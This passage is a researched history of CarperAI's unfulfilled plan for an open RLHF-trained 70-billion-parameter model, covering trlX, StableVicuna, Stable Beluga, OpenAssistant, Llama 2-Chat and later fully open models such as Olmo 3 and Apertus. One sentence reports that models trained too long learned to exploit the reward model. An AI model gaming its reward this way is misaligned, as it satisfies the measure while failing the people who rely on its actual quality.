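Havrilla and colleagues wrote that they had used trlX on models of up to 70 billion parameters, but the only detailed results they gave for models above 20 billion are speed tests. The largest test used Meta's 66-billion-parameter OPT model, with half the parameters frozen. trlX processed 0.043 samples per second on each GPU, a little over half the speed of DeepSpeed-Chat, a rival library that was using adapters. At that rate, 100 GPUs could finish a run as long as the conversation experiments in about three days, so if the speed held, computing power for the reinforcement learning stage was not the main problem.

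Castricato told Interconnects that CarperAI typically used about 100 GPUs to run PPO on models with 70 to 100 billion parameters, and needed an "insane" number of tricks to make training work at all. For example, the team had to separately train the network that estimates future reward before it could start training the main model.

The hardest problem was transferring the model's weights. One system trained the model and another generated its answers, so trlX had to copy the new weights across after each update. Castricato didn't think the team ever found an efficient way to do this. He also remembered work on CPUs, rather than GPUs, taking up something like 80% of the running time.

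Most training runs fail even when the setup works. Castricato thought the secret to PPO was to start many runs and stop the bad ones after three or four updates, perhaps keeping three out of 300. Havrilla and colleagues also stopped runs early, because models that trained for too long learned to exploit the reward model.

### ChatGPT and the missing explanation

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six weeks after CarperAI's announcement. Castricato remembered trlX's popularity on GitHub then exploding, mostly among hobbyists and bloggers, but CarperAI had designed it for companies with their own engineers and perhaps a thousand GPUs. The new users wanted help with models of around 400 million parameters while the team was busy with models a hundred times larger.

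Outsiders still expected the promised model. In March 2023, after the weights of Meta's LLaMA models leaked onto file-sharing networks, Clark (2023) predicted in *Import AI 319* that a fully open language model would probably come next, likely from Stability AI and CarperAI.

No one involved seems to have explained publicly why it didn't come. Neither Lambert nor Castricato brought it up. Castricato's account of the engineering trouble might explain a delay, but the lack of a base model would be a more fundamental obstacle. He said the team had tested PPO mostly on NVIDIA's models of about 100 billion parameters, which would be an odd choice if the team had its own 70-billion-parameter model.

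EleutherAI, which was to train that base model with Multi, was losing interest in such work. EleutherAI says it felt by late 2022 that "the torch had been passed", because other groups were now releasing large models. It turned to studying how models work, and in December it released Pythia, a family of models for that purpose, the largest with about 13 billion parameters. This change of focus is the best available clue to what happened, though EleutherAI did not connect it to CarperAI's plan.

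In a biographical note, Castricato (2023) listed jobs as team lead at CarperAI and head of large language models at Stability AI. He left in the summer of 2023 and returned to EleutherAI, later saying that he had missed being an engineer. CarperAI last updated trlX on 8 January 2024, a month after presenting the paper, and Good First Issue's *Repository Issues* still showed that date in July 2026.

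## Which models came out, from 2023 to now

CarperAI planned to train a base model with 70 billion parameters (Humanloop's figure) from scratch, fine-tune it using RLHF with newly collected human feedback, and release it under an open licence. CarperAI and Stability AI released several instruction-following models in 2023, but each had only one or two of these five features.

### StableVicuna

At the end of April 2023, CarperAI released StableVicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters. CarperAI made it by further tuning Vicuna, a chatbot that an academic group had built by tuning Meta's base model, LLaMA.

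CarperAI followed InstructGPT's three stages, using trlX for the reward model and PPO. For supervised fine-tuning, Stability AI listed 161,443 messages from the volunteer project OpenAssistant and almost 490,000 examples generated by two OpenAI models, so most of the example answers came from closed models.

StableVicuna's preference data also came from existing datasets, and none of it included comparisons of the model's own answers. Anthropic supplied 160,800 human judgements, a Stanford collection supplied 348,718 and OpenAssistant supplied 7,213.

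Because Meta restricted LLaMA to approved researchers, CarperAI published only the differences between StableVicuna's parameters and LLaMA's. If a parameter was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.53 in StableVicuna, the file held 0.03. Users had to apply to Meta for LLaMA's parameters and add the differences to them. The licence prohibited commercial use. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *StableVicuna* entry, CarperAI released the code for this addition but not the training code.

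Stability AI called StableVicuna "the first large-scale open source chatbot" trained with RLHF. Its nearest rival, OpenAssistant, had released chat models earlier that month. But Stanley (2023), one of OpenAssistant's developers, wrote on 15 April that models tuned with RLHF were still to come, so the earlier release does not contradict Stability AI's claim to be first. The description "open source" is harder to defend, because Stanley did not consider Vicuna fully open source given that it derived from LLaMA, and the same objection applies to StableVicuna.

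The claim that StableVicuna was the first is also good evidence that CarperAI had not already released the model announced in October 2022.

### StableLM and Stable Beluga

In April 2023 Stability AI released StableLM, a set of base models it had trained itself, in sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters, and said that versions with 15 to 65 billion would follow. The training dataset, an enlarged version of the Pile, contained 1.5 trillion tokens. A Chinchilla-optimal model with 65 billion parameters needs 1.3 trillion, so the largest StableLM would have been very close to the base model in CarperAI's plan. Stability AI did not say whether the two projects were connected.

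CarperAI had also been working on training text. The *CarperAI* page on Hugging Face lists three datasets from a second version of the Pile, last updated between December 2022 and March 2023. Two have "small" in their names and one has "dev", which suggests they were samples and work in progress.

The larger StableLM models don't seem to have come out. By June 2026, the menu on Stability AI's website listed models for images, video, audio and 3D, but no language models.

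In July 2023 CarperAI and Stability AI released Stable Beluga 1, built on Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, and Stable Beluga 2, built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which Meta had released days earlier. Stable Beluga 2 was the size that Humanloop had announced, but it was not trained with RLHF. Stability AI's *Meet Stable Beluga 1 and Stable Beluga 2* (2023) describes the training as supervised fine-tuning on 600,000 synthetic examples. The instructions in those examples came from older collections, including FLAN and T0, and the method followed Microsoft's Orca, a model that learned from GPT-4's step-by-step explanations.

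Stable Beluga 2 ranked first on Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models on 27 July. The leaderboard used automatically graded tests, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well the model handled ordinary requests. Stable Beluga 2's licence, like StableVicuna's, prohibited commercial use.

### What OpenAssistant's volunteers made

OpenAssistant collected new human feedback and published the results. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Volunteers wrote requests, answered as the assistant, and ranked each other's replies. They earned points on a leaderboard, and a "Trollboard" helped moderators find the people whose messages drew the most complaints.

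Volunteers wrote so many opening requests that the organisers had to choose among them by lottery. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 never got past the first message and only 10,968 were complete. According to Köpf and colleagues, the volunteers had a median age of 26 and 89.1% identified as male, so they weren't very representative.

OpenAssistant's most open model had 12 billion parameters and a licence that allowed commercial use. It was a version of EleutherAI's Pythia with supervised fine-tuning on the volunteers' data, but without RLHF. OpenAssistant later applied RLHF to a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model's Elo rating, a chess-style score for chatbots, rose from 979 to 1,068, but its score on a programming test fell from 0.20 to 0.15.

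Köpf and colleagues suspected that the preference data was partly to blame. OpenAssistant's volunteers had ranked answers written by people, while OpenAI's labellers had ranked answers written by a model. A reward model trained on human writing may be poor at judging a language model's mistakes. StableVicuna's reward model had a similar weakness, since its data didn't include StableVicuna's answers.

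### Llama 2-Chat

Meta released Llama 2-Chat, the closest match to CarperAI's plan, in July 2023, nine months after the announcement. The model came in three sizes, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and Meta had trained the base models from scratch.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta trained its models on 2 trillion tokens, or about 29 per parameter for the largest model. Training that model took 1.72 million A100-hours. By the six-operations rule, Meta's chips averaged about 43% of their peak speed, so the 40% assumed earlier for CarperAI's model was realistic. At $1.50 per A100-hour, the run would have cost about $2.6 million.

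A company that had raised $101 million could therefore have afforded Meta's computing, but Meta had far more human feedback. It collected 1,418,091 comparisons, nearly 200 times as many as StableVicuna took from OpenAssistant. The seven public collections that Touvron and colleagues listed held 1.5 million in total, over two-thirds of them from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches, to keep the reward model up to date as Llama 2-Chat's answers changed. Annotators wrote a request, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and said how much better their choice was. Touvron and colleagues used the strength of each preference by adding a margin m to the loss for each pair:

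$$
-\ln \sigma(s_w - s_l - m)
$$

The margin is larger when the annotator had a strong preference. With m = 1, a preferred answer that scores 2 points higher than the rejected one gives a loss of 0.31, compared with 0.13 without the margin. This trains the reward model to score answers further apart when people found them very different.

For most of the project, Meta used rejection sampling instead of PPO. In rejection sampling, the language model writes several answers to a request, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on that one. Meta added PPO only for the last version. An earlier version had become worse at writing rhyming poems, which Meta fixed by also training on the best answers from previous rounds.

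Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on 27,540 example answers of its own and set aside millions from other sources. When Touvron and colleagues compared 180 of Meta's examples with the tuned model's answers, they were surprised to find that the model's were often as good. They then had annotators spend more of their time comparing the model's answers.

Meta also trained a separate reward model for safety, with its own comparisons, so that Llama 2-Chat would learn to refuse unsafe requests.

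Llama 2-Chat's licence is too restrictive for the model to count as fully open. Meta required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and it banned everyone from using the model's output to improve other language models, so researchers could not use Llama 2-Chat to write training examples for their own open models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, said that Llama 2 did not qualify. IBM's *What is Llama 2?* attributes the initiative's objection to the limit on large companies and Meta's list of prohibited uses. Lambert, who was then at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2023) that Llama 2 was "not a fully open source system".

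| | Parameters | New base model | RLHF | New human feedback | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarperAI's plan | 70 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Open source", no licence named |
| StableVicuna | 13 billion | No | Yes | No | Non-commercial |
| StableLM, tuned versions | 3 and 7 billion | Yes | No | No | Non-commercial |
| Stable Beluga 2 | 70 billion | No | No | No | Non-commercial |
| OpenAssistant on Pythia | 12 billion | No | No | Yes | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed |
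| OpenAssistant on LLaMA | 30 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Research only |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Commercial use allowed, with limits |

### How open the "open" models were

A licence covers only part of what an outsider needs to study or rebuild a model. In June 2023, a month before Llama 2 came out, *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) graded 15 supposedly open alternatives to ChatGPT on 13 features, including training data, weights, feedback data, code and documentation. At most half of the projects shared the data from their feedback stage. None had a peer-reviewed paper, and several were little more than wrappers around closed models.

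OpenAssistant and a set of models from BigScience, the collaboration behind T0, were at the top of the list. BigScience had trained those models with supervised fine-tuning and no RLHF, so a high openness grade did not mean that a project had done what CarperAI planned.

Many projects also inherited problems from the models and data they built on. StableVicuna's developers could not publish LLaMA's training text because they never had it. Liesenfeld and colleagues gave the example of Baize, a dataset made by having ChatGPT talk to itself, which was released for research only. The makers of the Falcon models used Baize and then advertised Falcon as ready for commercial use.

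By these standards, Llama 2-Chat was only partly open. Meta described its methods in detail but did not publish the training text or its 1.4 million human preference comparisons. Other labs could run and retrain the model, but they could not check how particular judgements had shaped its behaviour.

### What became of CarperAI and its partners

CarperAI's Hugging Face page was still up in June 2026, with 14 models and seven datasets. None of them had changed since December 2024, and the StableVicuna demo was paused. The ten most recently updated models included StableVicuna, some code-editing tools and the Reddit summarisers, but none had 70 billion parameters.

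trlX remains available too, though dormant, under the permissive MIT licence. The newest version listed by ecosyste.ms, 0.7.0, added PPO through NVIDIA's NeMo software for very large models. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, still included trlX among 14 representative training frameworks, but they credited it with no tools for managing rewards.

TRL, from Hugging Face, was one of the frameworks that did better in their comparison. Castricato told Interconnects that he and Alex Havrilla had started trlX as a copy of TRL, which was then buggy and abandoned. They had meant to merge their changes back into TRL but ended up rewriting the code instead. Hugging Face later revived TRL.

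By early 2024 Castricato had founded Synth Labs, a startup working on synthetic data for alignment, and was still doing research at EleutherAI. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, one of the two companies that were to collect the human feedback. That August Anthropic hired most of the staff of the other company, Humanloop, along with its founders, including Habib. It is unclear what happened to Multi.

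### Fully open models in 2025 and 2026

The cost of human feedback continued to hold back open projects. In *Tülu 3*, a 2024 essay, Lambert, by then at the Seattle non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), wrote that open groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. Ai2 instead generated most of its data with language models. It tuned Meta's Llama 3.1, in sizes up to 70 billion parameters, and published the data, the code and the full recipe. Lambert reported that Ai2's models beat Meta's own tuned versions at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

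That still left Meta in control of the base model. Ai2 removed this dependence with its Olmo models, and it publishes their pretraining text too. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) described models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage. Training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips, and they put the cost at $2.75 million. Tuning took about nine of those days. InstructGPT's tuning used less than 2% of its computing, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Olmo's counts elapsed time and includes repeated trial runs.

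Ai2 trained Olmo 3 with supervised fine-tuning, then Direct Preference Optimization, then reinforcement learning, largely with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Ai2 also trained some versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. CarperAI had asked in 2022 how much supervised fine-tuning mattered, and outsiders can now study that question with public models and data.

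Apertus, whose larger version has 70 billion parameters, is also fully open. The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained it from scratch and released it in September 2025. They used 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter for the larger version, which is over ten times the Chinchilla ratio. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe an October 2026 update that can also process images and audio in *Apertus 1.5*. They released the weights, training data, preference pairs and code. The model has an Apache 2.0 licence, but users must accept an acceptable use policy before downloading it.

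Apertus matches CarperAI's plan on size, base model and licence, and its developers published much more than CarperAI had promised. But they used a language model to judge the answers in their preference data, whereas CarperAI had planned to ask people.

A model's size also no longer reliably predicts how well it follows instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey checkable instructions such as a word limit, Ettinger and colleagues measured a score of 93.8% for Olmo 3.1 Think, which has 32 billion parameters. The first Apertus, with 70 billion parameters, scored 70.4%, and K2-V2, another fully open model of that size, scored 85.3%.

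Between August and November 2026, Ai2 announced no successor to Olmo 3, but in October it released new software for training larger models. Other developers have adopted Ai2's way of releasing models. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD's chips, with 2.8 billion parameters active for each token. The model comes with data mixtures, training code and checkpoints from every major stage.

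*Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how tuning changes the way models use what they know, uses Olmo and Apertus partly because their checkpoints let researchers compare the same model before and after each stage of training.
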